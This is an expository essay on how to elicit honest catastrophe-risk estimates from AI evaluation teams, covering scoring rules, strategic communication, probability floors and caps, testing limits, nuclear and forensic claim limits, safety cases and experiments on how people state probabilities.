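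The company could also hide the threshold or choose it at random. Suppose it draws the threshold evenly between 0 and 10% after seeing the report. Each point of understatement then raises the chance of release by ten percentage points, rather than settling the decision. With K = 1 and B = 0.0004, a team whose belief is well inside that range understates it by only 0.2 points. Every such team understates by the same amount, so a reader who knows the stake can add it back. But the company will sometimes release a model with a stated risk of 8% and hold back one with a stated risk of 0.5%.

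A team may also have a stake in the event itself. If money would be worth only a tenth as much to its members after a catastrophe, they will care mostly about scoring well when nothing happens. Under the Brier score they would then report a belief of 1% as about 0.1%, even if they did not care whether the company released the model. A floor of 1% would happen to correct this. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, offers a test for such distortions that adds one question. The examiner elicits the belief with a score that sets the reporter's chance of winning a prize, then finds an action that would make the event more likely. The reporter chooses between two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings both the prize and the action, and tails brings neither. In the second, heads brings only the prize, and tails brings only the action. Reporters who choose the first toss have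 overstated the event's probability, and those who choose the second have understated it.

For an AI model, the event could be "no catastrophe" and the action could be an additional safeguard. A team that wanted both the prize and the safeguard would reveal that it had overstated the chance of safety. But Tsakas designed the test for reporters with a stake in whether the event happens, so it would not expose a team that simply wants the model released.

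### When the decision hides the outcome

So far we have assumed that the team gets a score whatever the company decides. In reality, if the company holds a model back, nobody finds out whether releasing it would have led to a catastrophe, so the team's stated probability can't be scored.

The obvious solution, scoring only the released models, breaks ordinary proper scoring even for a team with no stake in the release. If the score is a penalty, the team can avoid it by reporting a figure above the threshold. If the company instead pays $1 minus the Brier penalty, the team loses the payment whenever the company delays the release. Even a team that is certain of catastrophe then earns about 2 cents by writing "1%" and nothing by writing "100%".

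*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. It pays each forecaster for improving on the previous forecast. The current forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind two-fifths. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one-third. If she says so, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing for correcting the solar forecast because the company never learns whether solar would have been profitable. If she reports her real belief about solar but falsely says that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she expects to be paid for the correction.

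Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the forecasts determine the action with certainty, no score can make the truth strictly the best report about every action. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, then characterised all the scores that make truthful reports at least as good as any others. These are decision scoring rules, in which the payment depends on the forecast, the outcome and how the decision-maker chose the action.

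For a threshold of 1%, one such rule pays nothing after a delay and offers a bet after a release, with a larger bet for a lower reported risk. On one scale, a report of "0.1%" earns $99 if nothing happens and costs $17,901 if there is a catastrophe. A team that believes the risk is 0.1% expects to gain $81 from that report, while a team that believes it is 3% expects to lose $441. The rule gives teams with beliefs below 1% a strict incentive to state them exactly. Teams with higher beliefs earn nothing whichever figure above 1% they report, so the decision-maker cannot rely on them to distinguish 2% from 50%. For decisions about this one threshold, capping reports at 1% would therefore lose no information that the payments could elicit.

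To get truthful figures above the threshold as well, a company must sometimes release models it thinks are too dangerous. Chen and Kash show that strict incentives for honest reporting are always possible if every action has some chance of being chosen. One way is to divide the score by the probability of the action taken, so that the decision doesn't affect the expected score. If the company released one in a hundred of the models above the threshold, it would multiply the scores of the released models' teams by 100. Out of a thousand models with a 10% risk each, it would release about ten and expect one catastrophe. A smaller release probability would reduce the expected number of catastrophes but make the scores for released models even larger.

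Chen and colleagues suggest asking for a recommendation instead of a probability. Suppose a team earns nothing if it recommends a delay. If it recommends a release, it earns $1 if no catastrophe follows and loses $99 if one does. A team that thinks a release would lead to catastrophe with probability p expects to earn 1 − 100p dollars by recommending it, so it does so only if p is below 1%. The company never has to release a model against its judgement or find out what a delayed model would have done.

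A stake in the decision also distorts this yes-or-no answer much less than it distorts an exact figure. If the team gains 4 cents from a release, the point at which it switches its recommendation moves from 1% to 1.04%. Under a Brier score with K = $100, which has the same range of payments, that gain would let the team report beliefs up to 3% as "1%". A gain of $1 moves the limit to 2% for the recommendation and to 11% for the Brier score. The recommendation does better because it concentrates all of the incentive at the threshold, whereas the Brier score spreads it over every probability. This is a serious argument for a censored report, "below 1%" or "1% or more", when one known threshold governs the decision. The report would be much less useful to anyone applying a different threshold.

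The two repairs solve different problems. Chen and Kash assume that the expert does not care which action the decision-maker takes, and Boutilier assumes that the event does not depend on the decision. Neither assumption holds for a company's risk assessment. For the recommendation, deducting B after each release would solve both problems, but only if the company knew B and the team could pay the $99 after a catastrophe.

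### Why biased experts may send only coarse messages

Most experts receive neither scores nor compensation. They give their opinion, and the decision-maker interprets it in the light of what they stand to gain. Economists call such communication cheap talk if lying costs nothing and nobody can check the message. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, show that the expert then reveals, in effect, only which of several intervals contains the true value. The closer the two parties' preferences, the more informative the communication can be. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it. The theorem itself is correct.)

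Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10%. The company chooses a level of protection to match the risk, but the team wants protection suited to a risk one percentage point lower. Reports would not stay exact, because if the company believed them, a team that believed 5% would say "4%". The company would learn to add a point, and the team would then subtract another. The most informative stable outcome has two messages, one for risks below 7% and one for risks above. The company reads them as 3.5% and 8.5%, the averages of the two intervals. A team that believes exactly 7% wants protection for 6%, which is halfway between those averages, so it has no reason to prefer either message.

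If the team's bias is only 0.2 points, five messages are possible, and the lowest covers 0 to 3.6%. The intervals are widest at the low end, where the team's reassurance is least believable. If the bias is 2.5 points or more, the company learns nothing from the team.

A coarse grid can therefore honestly reflect how much a biased expert can credibly convey. However, the institution cannot put the borders wherever it likes. If it defined "low" as 0 to 5% and "high" as 5 to 10%, and read each word as the middle of its band, a team that believed 5.8% would say "low". Once readers allowed for this, teams with higher beliefs would say "low" too, and the effective border would rise to 7%. The published definitions would then be wrong, although everyone who understood the incentives could still interpret the words.

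A release decision leaves even less room for detail, because the company only chooses between yes and no. Suppose the company wants to release only if the risk is below 1%. If the team would like to release anything up to 1.8%, the average risk when it recommends release is 0.9%, so the company can follow the recommendation. If the team would like to release anything up to 3%, the average is 1.5%, and a company that understands this should ignore the recommendation.

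Only part of a developer's report is cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Outsiders with access to the model can repeat a test of its skill at breaking into computers and compare the results, but they cannot check in the same way whether the team believes that the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%. The theory therefore gives some support to stating overall risk coarsely, but none to reporting test results coarsely.

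### Limits as a restraint on a biased agent

In cheap talk, the decision-maker is free to reinterpret every message. Delegation theory gives her more power by letting her commit in advance to a set of permitted decisions, from which the better-informed agent picks one. An example is a rule that the decision-maker will act on the reported figure as it stands, but the figure may not be below 1%.

Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, trace the idea to Holmström's 1977 model. He assumed that every state is equally likely, that losses grow with the square of the error, and that the agent's bias is constant. The best set of decisions to allow the agent is then an interval that excludes the extreme in the direction of the agent's bias. For an agent who prefers high decisions, Ball and Gao's formula sets the cap at the decision that is best on average across the cases where the cap binds.

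For a team that prefers low figures, the formula gives a floor. If the team is the same as before, with risks spread evenly from 0 to 10% and a bias of one point, the best floor is 1%. The team reports 1% whenever it believes the risk is below 2%, and the average risk in those cases is 1%. The floor reduces the company's average squared error from 0.93 to 0.87 squared percentage points. Under cheap talk with two messages, the error would be 3.1, so most of the benefit comes from the company's commitment to take the figures at face value, and only a little from the floor.

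Capping the same team's stated probabilities at 5% would raise the average squared error from 0.93 to 4.67, because it would suppress warnings that even a biased team was willing to give. A cap makes sense for an agent who exaggerates risks, such as an adviser who gets all the blame for a disaster and none of the profit from a release. For a developer that wants to release its product, this theory supports only a floor.

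Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, prove that an interval is still best under more general conditions if the two parties' preferences are aligned enough. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, examine a bias that varies with the state. According to Ball and Gao, if the bias varies strongly enough, the best set in that model contains only two decisions, which amounts to a very coarse grid. Melumad and Shibano also find that with enough disagreement, communication helps the decision-maker but harms the informed party. They suggest this may help explain why laws and regulations sometimes restrict what decision-makers can ask.

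In all of these models, the agent already knows the answer. An evaluation team has to find it out, and Ball and Gao show that this changes the best rule. In their model, the agent chooses how much effort to put into an experiment that may reveal the truth. If the agent's bias is small enough, the decision-maker should forbid the decisions close to the one the agent would choose without any information. In the example, a team that had tested nothing would like to report 4%, the average risk of 5% minus its bias of one point. If figures around 4% were forbidden, the untested team would have to report a figure further from the one it prefers, which would encourage it to investigate. A floor can have the opposite effect, because it weakens the incentive to measure low risks.

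Delegation needs a decision-maker who is separate from the agent, knows roughly how large the agent's bias is, and keeps to the rule. An organisation that assesses its own product meets few of these conditions. A company's board might be the decision-maker for an evaluation team, and a regulator might be the decision-maker for the company. But if the company writes its own floor, can change it before a launch and makes the release decision itself, nobody is restraining the biased party. Anthropic's account of its own incentives offers some evidence of how large the bias is at one developer.

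Even a separate decision-maker finds commitment difficult. She sees a report of "4%", infers that the team believes 5%, and is tempted to act on 5%. If she does, the team will shade its next report further. Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational delegation*, study decision-makers who keep their word because they expect to deal with the agent repeatedly. A bank supervisor is in that position, but an authority that judges a few major AI releases a year has less reason to keep its word.

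The best floor also depends on the range of plausible risks. If the risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1%, and the team's bias were 0.1 percentage points, the best floor would be 0.1%. When the only choice is between release and delay, a floor below the threshold doesn't constrain the team, because the team can still get a release by reporting any figure between the floor and the threshold.

### Coarse grades and the willingness to report

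Another argument for coarse reports is that more people may be willing to report. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, ask why certifiers often measure quality precisely and then publish only "pass". They argue that a firm with a mediocre product will not pay for a certificate that reveals its mediocrity, but may pay for the same certificate that better firms receive. The public then learns something about more products.

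In their basic example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and applying for a certificate costs the firm c, measured on the same scale. Consumers assume that an uncertified product has the average quality of all uncertified products. If the certifier publishes exact grades, only firms with quality above 2c apply. At c = 0.4 that is the top fifth, and the average squared error of consumers' estimates is 0.043. With a single pass mark at 0.5, half of the firms apply and the error falls to 0.021. An "honours" scheme, which publishes exact grades above 0.8 and a plain "pass" between 0.4 and 0.8, reduces the error further to 0.011.

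Real labels fit this pattern. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary environmental labels from OECD countries, and only five of these gave exact grades or had more than a few levels. All five mandatory labels were fine-grained or exact. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product has met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label on large appliances gives their energy use.

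Some AI developers might likewise agree to publish "below 1%" but refuse to publish "0.7%". But in the model, an independent certifier measures quality perfectly and chooses the grades to inform the public. A developer assessing its own product measures the risk imperfectly and may choose the categories itself, perhaps so that its system shares a label with safer ones. The argument also depends on reporting being voluntary. If the law requires developers to publish their estimates, coarse categories no longer persuade anyone to report who would otherwise have stayed silent.

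Even where reporting is voluntary, the honours scheme is a poor precedent for a floor. It gives exact grades to the best products and groups the middling ones together. For AI models, that would mean publishing exact figures for the lowest risks, which a floor removes. A floor with a censored label is more like the simpler pass mark. Harbaugh and Rasmusen find a pass mark most informative only in some cases, such as when high quality is rare and certification is expensive.

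## When the evidence cannot support a very small number

A team with no stake in a release can still greatly understate its risk, because the team's evidence may be too weak to support a very small number. If testers ask a model 300 times for help with a cyberattack and it refuses every time, they can't conclude that it would comply only once in a million attempts, because a model that complies far more often could easily have passed the same test. The best argument for floors starts from this mismatch between the evidence and the reported number.

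### What a clean test record can show

If a model fails each test with probability p and the tests are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The standard 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. For small p the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. A model that failed 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of passing all 300. The chance would be 74% for a model that failed 0.1% of the time and 97% for one that failed 0.01% of the time, so 300 clean tests hardly distinguish between those two. Supporting "below 0.1%" takes about 3,000 clean tests, and supporting "below one in a million" takes three million. If one test fails, supporting "below 1%" takes 473 tests in total rather than 300.

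Nuclear engineers use the same arithmetic. A common position that ONR, the British nuclear regulator, shares with regulators abroad calls for about 50,000 failure-free tests to show, with 99% confidence, that software fails at most once in 10,000 demands. It also states that such a calculation works only if the tests reflect the conditions of real use, the tests are independent, and the testers detect every failure.

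AI evaluations can break all three conditions. If 300 prompts are 30 ideas, each in ten near-identical wordings, they may carry no more information than 30 tests, and the bound rises to 9.5%. If graders overlook a third of the dangerous answers, 300 clean tests support only a bound of 1.5%. And if real attackers are more skilled than the testers, the bound does not apply to their attempts.

An upper bound is also different from an estimate. Someone who starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely should estimate it at 1/(n + 2) after n tests with no failures. After 300 tests, that is 0.33%, about a third of the 1% upper bound from the 3/n rule. The rule therefore justifies saying "our tests support a failure rate below 1%", but not reporting a clamped estimate of "1%".

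### Why testing runs out

Some safety requirements are far beyond what anyone can test. An often-quoted requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. This is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether engineers could demonstrate reliability of this order in software before using it.

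They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program's failure rate and then watches it run without fault for a time t₀. The probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 faultless hours, the observer should therefore give even odds that the next 1,000 will be faultless. Even odds on a billion faultless hours would require a test of a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Similarly, if testers know only that an AI model refused all 300 attempts to misuse it, they should think it about as likely as not to comply at least once in the next 300, and a popular model will face far more attempts than that.

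Even when testers run many copies of a system at once, confirming a very small failure probability can take too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers would wait over a million years, on average, to see the first failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. The wait is much shorter for systems that rarely have to act but can be tested quickly. If the same system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the average wait with one copy would be 16 days.

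Language models are closer to this exception than flight controls are, because testers can run automated attempts in parallel around the clock. A team may well be able to run three million attempts. But three million scripted attempts are weak evidence about what a patient expert could do, and nobody can run a trial of the catastrophe the team is supposed to assess.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't provide enough evidence for a very small number either. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from a military-style command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Developers find the common faults first, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only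 about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired program. The same problems arise when a developer retrains a model after testers break its safeguards.

Engineers can try to build a very reliable system from several moderately reliable ones. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, describe three versions of a program that run once a second and vote on each action. Each version fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the chance that the system fails within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. The claim that the system is very reliable therefore depends almost entirely on independence, which engineers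 could confirm only by the same impossibly long tests.

Failures are unlikely to be independent, because some inputs are harder than others for every version. The three safeguards that each fail 0.1% of the time would all fail together once in a billion requests if their failures were independent. But suppose that 1% of requests are unusually deceptive, and that each safeguard fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest. Each safeguard still fails 0.1% of the time overall, but a request now gets past all three once in 100,000 times, 10,000 times as often as under independence.

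Very reliable systems may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that engineers can rarely know in advance that they have built such a system. To be sure of extreme reliability after a feasible test, an observer must have been nearly sure of it beforehand, and that prior confidence needs a scientific basis. A good track record is a weaker basis than people tend to assume. If a development method has succeeded in ten projects out of ten and we know nothing else about it, the chance that the next project succeeds is 11/12, or about 92%.

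### When the argument may be wrong

A team can also calculate a risk from a theory of how a disaster would happen, and the result can be any size. At an Oxford conference, the physicist Mangano put the probability that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster at less than 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance of a mistake in such an estimate is much larger than the estimate.

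Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn the objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. A report that calculates the risk from the argument gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability that matters for the decision is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

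Suppose a team calculates a risk of one in a million, but there is a 0.1% chance that its argument is wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The calculated risk then contributes 0.999 in a million to the total and the possible error contributes 10 in a million, so the total is about 11 in a million. If the team refined its figure to one in a trillion, the total would still be about 10 in a million. The possibility of error creates a natural floor, which depends on the quality of the argument. It hardly affects larger risks. For example, a calculated risk of 10% would remain almost exactly 10%.

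The chance that an argument is wrong is hard to measure, but it is probably higher than 0.1%. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives can depend on the dose.

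Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is sound by dividing it into theory, model and calculation, all of which must be adequate. For an AI risk assessment, the theory might be that success on laboratory tasks predicts success in real attacks, and the model a list of ways an attack could unfold. If a reviewer gives the theory a 95% chance of being adequate, the model 90% if the theory holds, and the calculation 99%, the whole argument has about an 85% chance of being sound.

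Ord and colleagues point out that when the calculated risk is almost zero, nearly any alternative is higher, although they accept that in general an error could just as well mean the true risk is lower. The same reasoning also supports caps on extremely high probabilities. It does not support a 5% cap on the risk of catastrophe, because doubts about an argument are no reason to lower a calculated risk of 10% to 5%.

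Independent arguments answer a second objection, that no team could ever justify a very small number because every argument might be wrong. If the team in the example finds a second argument for the same conclusion, also with a 0.1% chance of error, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. If the risk when both are wrong is still 1%, the total risk falls from 11 in a million to just over 1 in a million. As with the voting programs, this works only if the two arguments don't share a mistake.

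The formula doesn't support any particular floor. The error term alone would reach 1% if, for example, the argument had a 10% chance of being wrong and the risk were 10% in that case. Those values may be reasonable for a new kind of AI system whose failures nobody understands well, but they are far too high for a large asteroid impact, which experts put at about one in a billion per year. A universal floor of 1% would multiply that estimate by ten million.

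A floor can also correct for the same error twice. Suppose a team calculates a risk of 0.1% but thinks its argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk would be 3%. The total risk is then 0.39%, and a 1% floor would raise it again. If the true risk is 0.39%, reports of 0.1% and 1% have about the same expected logarithmic score, and a report of 0.39% does better than either. A floor is most useful when teams don't make the correction themselves.

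### How nuclear regulators limit claims

A claim limit is the lowest failure probability that may be claimed for a system without further evidence. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for nuclear inspectors, contains several. Under one of them, plant operators may not normally claim less than about a 30% chance that a computer-based system fails when it has to act, "unless a sufficiently robust justification can demonstrate the appropriateness of a lower value". To justify a lower value, the operator must show excellent practice at every stage of development, and independent assessors must examine the finished system.

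The lowest figure an operator can eventually claim depends on the system's class. It is 1% for the least critical class, 0.1% for the middle one and one in 10,000 for the most critical. ONR calls one in 10,000 "the best (minimum) that can justifiably be claimed" when the operator relies on one computer, but adds that future advances in software engineering could justify a lower figure. The regulators' common position is slightly softer and requires that claims below one in 10,000 "shall be treated with extreme caution".

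IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, allows a smaller number than ONR's guide. The guide matches its most critical class to a band in the standard that extends down to one in 100,000, but the guide itself stops at one in 10,000. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most demanding systems, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

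ONR applies its limit to claims that operators can support with 95 to 99% confidence, and does not treat it as a belief about how often systems fail. For the risk analysis of a whole plant, which normally uses best estimates, ONR may accept a figure below one in 10,000 if the operator can defend it. This keeps the operator's best estimate separate from the figure the evidence supports with high confidence, whereas a single clamped report would merge the two.

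The limit also affects how engineers build plants. An operator who needs a failure probability of one in a million can't get it from one computer, however good, and has to add a different kind of protection. If a plant needs several different systems for its most important safety functions and one is computer-based, ONR expects another to work without a computer. The common position also forbids operators to reach one in 10,000 by multiplying the claimed 10% failure probabilities of four systems, a calculation that assumes the systems fail independently.

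The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar rule for human error. When analysts combine several operator errors in one accident sequence, its guidance suggests a joint probability of no less than about one in 100,000. Multiplying the separate error rates could give a much smaller number, but it would leave out unmodelled events that could disable the whole crew's response.

Littlewood and Strigini quote an aviation certification document that sets no numerical target for software errors because "currently available methods do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". Certifiers rely on good development practice instead. This avoids unsupported numbers but leaves a gap in any calculation of the total risk to the aircraft. A claim limit would at least give analysts a cautious number to enter.

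Cautious numbers also cause problems when a risk model contains many of them, as the example of floors on twenty pathways showed. A research report for ONR recommends more guidance on representing digital control systems in plant risk models, partly to reduce conservatism and let analysts test a wider range of assumptions.

### Forensic limits and the size of the database

Forensic scientists can tie a limit more directly to their evidence because they often know how many samples they have tested. *Calculating LRs for presence of body fluids from mRNA assay data* (2022) describes a method that uses RNA to identify body fluids in a stain. A few hundred samples without the fluid cannot show that a result is rare enough among such samples to justify a likelihood ratio of 10,000. The paper therefore suggests, as a rough and very cautious rule, that the ratio should not exceed the number of samples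 without the fluid. For its data, this gives a cap in the hundreds and a floor of one divided by the cap.

Vergeer and colleagues proposed a more formal method in 2016. Morrison and Poh explain and test it in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence*. A laboratory first runs its system on pairs of samples, such as voice recordings, whose origins it knows. It then imagines one additional result that points strongly in the wrong direction. If that single error would make a court's decisions worse than they would be with no evidence, the result is too extreme to report. The laboratory replaces any ratio beyond this limit with the limit itself.

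With 300 pairs from different sources, the upper bound is always below 301, because one imagined false match would already make the rate of false matches one in 301. More pairs allow a higher bound. The logic is close to that of the 3/n rule, except that the laboratory allows for one error it hasn't seen instead of asking how many it could have missed.

Morrison and Poh doubt that replacing every extreme value with the same number is the best solution. In their simulations with ten scores of each kind, these bounds were the most conservative of the methods they compared, and they suggest the bounds may be too conservative. They also dislike the "cliff edge", where a result far beyond the bound receives the same ratio as one that barely reaches it. Their alternatives pull every ratio towards 1, more strongly when data are scarce. One of them adds the equivalent of five made-up data points,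 spread evenly so that they favour neither side.

This is an attractive alternative to a floor because it tempers extreme claims but can still rank them. However, in the same simulations, a method based on neutral prior beliefs still often overstated the strength of the evidence, and Morrison and Poh admit that the choice of five data points is arbitrary.

The British cap of one billion for DNA evidence does not change with the laboratory's own error rate. Suppose a laboratory mixes up samples and reports a false match for one innocent suspect in a million. The chance of a false match is then about one in a million, whether the profile would match a random stranger one time in a billion or one time in a trillion. The cap hides a difference that hardly matters here, but a juror who takes one in a billion as the chance of any false match would still underestimate that chance by a factor of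 a thousand.

### Fixed limits and limits that evidence can move

These arguments all support limits that depend on the evidence in each case. A fixed limit such as 1% will be too strict for some cases and too lax for others. The table compares a fixed 1% floor with the probabilities that tests with no failures can support. Its third column gives the expected failure rate for someone who began with no view about that rate.

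| Clean independent tests | 95% upper bound | Expected failure rate | Lowest report under a 1% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 3.1% | 1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.33% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.033% | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.0033% | 1% |

Under the fixed floor, a team with 30 tests may report 1%, although its tests cannot rule out a rate of 9%. The same figure is the lowest that a team with 30,000 tests may report, even if its tests support a claim of 0.01%. A limit that falls as evidence accumulates gives teams more reason to keep testing, because further tests can lower the figure they are allowed to report.

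Background knowledge about what attacks require can also justify a very low number, even when a team has run only a few tests. If a model can't complete even the easiest step of an attack, a team may reasonably believe that the risk is far below 1%. The team should be free to say so, as long as it explains where the number comes from and what would make it wrong.

The main advantage of a fixed limit is that it is hard to manipulate. Without one, a team that wants a release could run thousands of near-identical tests, count them as independent, and claim a much smaller bound. It could also give its own argument a 99.99% chance of being sound. A regulator can check compliance with a fixed floor at a glance, but it needs experts to judge whether 3,000 tests were 3,000 separate pieces of evidence.

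ONR's rules combine the two approaches. The operator starts from a pessimistic default and must supply evidence for anything lower, which independent assessors check. The rules also set a firm limit of one in 10,000, which only better techniques could change. Littlewood and Strigini cite the same figure from a draft British guide of 1991, and ONR still used it in 2023. Perhaps the evidence that engineers can gather about complex software has not improved enough to justify a change. But the lack of change also suggests that the limit may be fixed in practice, even if better techniques could in principle change it.

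### Confidence in an AI safety case

A developer can justify a release with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The safety case's main claim might be that the risk of catastrophe is at most 1%. Readers need to know how confident the developer is in that claim, because "95% confident that the risk is at most 1%" does not mean the overall risk is at most 1%.

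Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to combine the two numbers by assuming that the system fails whenever the argument's assumptions are false. If the 95% is the developer's degree of belief in the claim, the overall risk could be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%, or almost 6%. Assuming certain catastrophe is very pessimistic, but even if the risk were 10% whenever the claim was false, the overall risk could be as high as 1.45%, which is above a release threshold of 1%.

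Claiming an extremely low risk adds little unless the developer can also defend very high confidence in the safety case behind the claim. Under the pessimistic assumption, a developer that claims a risk of at most 0.1% needs about 99.1% confidence in its safety case to keep the overall figure below 1%. Lowering the claim to one in a million would reduce the required confidence only to about 99.0%.

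Following ONR's practice, a developer could publish its best estimate alongside the claim its evidence supports. The team that believes the risk is 0.1% might write: "Our best estimate is 0.1%. The evidence we can defend supports a claim that the risk is below 1%, with 95% confidence." A regulator could then apply a limit to the second figure without changing the first.

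## What elicitation experiments show about how people state probabilities

In theory, a proper scoring rule makes people state exactly what they believe. Experimenters can check this by telling participants the correct probability and paying them to repeat it. If many participants give a different figure even when no rule forbids the correct one, caps and floors cannot be the only source of distortion in risk reports.

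### What happens when people see the payoffs

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, ran such a test with undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a red or a blue urn was selected at random. Participants knew the probability of red, which was 20, 30, 50, 70 or 80%, and had to state it on a slider marked in whole percentages.

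Participants could win $8 under a binarized scoring rule, which turns the Brier score into a chance of winning. A participant who reported a probability q that the urn was red won with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if it was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. If the true probability of red was 80%, reporting 80% gave an 84% chance of winning, and reporting 70% gave 83%. In theory, honest reporting is the best strategy even for people who dislike risk, as long as they want the best chance of the prize.

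Every participant read that honest reports gave the best chance of winning, but the groups received different amounts of detail. One group of 60 saw the exact winning chances for each figure they considered. A second group of 59 saw these chances and also had a calculator that combined the two chances into one. A third group of 60 saw no numbers. The last column of the table covers rounds where the true figure was not 50%. It gives the share of all reports in those rounds that were wrong and lay between the true figure and 50%.

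| What participants knew about the payoffs | Wrong reports when the true figure was 50% | Wrong reports when it was another figure | Reports pulled towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that honesty was best | 24% | 20% | 6% |
| Exact winning chances | 25% | 53% | 28% |
| Exact winning chances, with calculator | 22% | 40% | 17% |

Explaining the payoffs more than doubled the share of wrong reports when the true figure was not 50%, mostly because more reports shifted towards the centre. Wrong reports in the group that saw the winning chances were off by an average of 17 percentage points, too much to be explained by entry mistakes. Only 15% of that group reported the right figure in every round, compared with half of those who saw no numbers.

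The participants seem to have been hedging. If the chance of red is 80%, reporting 70% lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. Many people like that trade, although it makes them slightly less likely to win overall. One participant explained that reporting 50% secured a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up. Danz and colleagues also had other participants choose directly between pairs of winning chances, without asking about beliefs. Most failed to pick the pair with the best overall chance of winning, and their choices again leaned towards the centre.

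An institution could tell its experts that honest reporting is in their best interest and give them the formula only on request. Only one of the 60 participants who saw no numbers asked for it. But this approach would probably not work for long with people who forecast regularly. Another 60 participants began without numbers but learned after each round what chance of winning their report had given them. Their share of wrong reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two.

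The pull towards the centre can also hide differences between groups. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment in which men were more overconfident than women about their performance in a contest. They found the same gap when participants did not see the payoffs, but no gap when participants saw them. If evaluation teams shade all their figures towards 50%, a safe model and a risky one will look more alike than the teams believe they are.

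Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa confirmed the centre bias in their *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*. They reanalysed the original data, which shows that the analysis holds up but not that other people would behave the same way. In an online study, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several ways of paying people for their stated beliefs with simply asking for them. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of the study, methods with better theoretical properties did not always produce better data.

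Danz and colleagues tested no stated probability below 20%, so we can only extrapolate their results to catastrophic risks. Suppose a team believes the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% and plays for a prize under the same rule. If it reported 10% instead of 0.1%, its chance of winning would rise from 0.2% to 19% if the catastrophe happened, and fall from almost 100% to 99% if it didn't. A team that found this attractive would report 10% even without a floor, so a floor of 1% would not affect its report.

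People do not seem to avoid the ends of the scale altogether. In some rounds, participants saw balls drawn from the urn that revealed its colour with certainty, and 84.5% of the reports in those cases, across all the groups, were exactly 0 or 100%, as they should have been. People may therefore state certainty when they have it, yet still hedge when a probability is small but not zero. The experiment did not cover these small probabilities, where a floor matters most.

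### Rounding when nobody requires it

People also round probabilities when no rule requires it. The Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans, asks respondents for the percent chance of events such as living to 75, losing their job or moving to a nursing home. They may give any whole number from 0 to 100. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), Manski and Molinari found strong evidence of rounding in the survey's 2006 data. In *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (2018), Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari used data from 2002 to 2014, with an average of 107 answers per person. In each wave, only 13 to 18% of respondents gave even one answer that was not a multiple of five.

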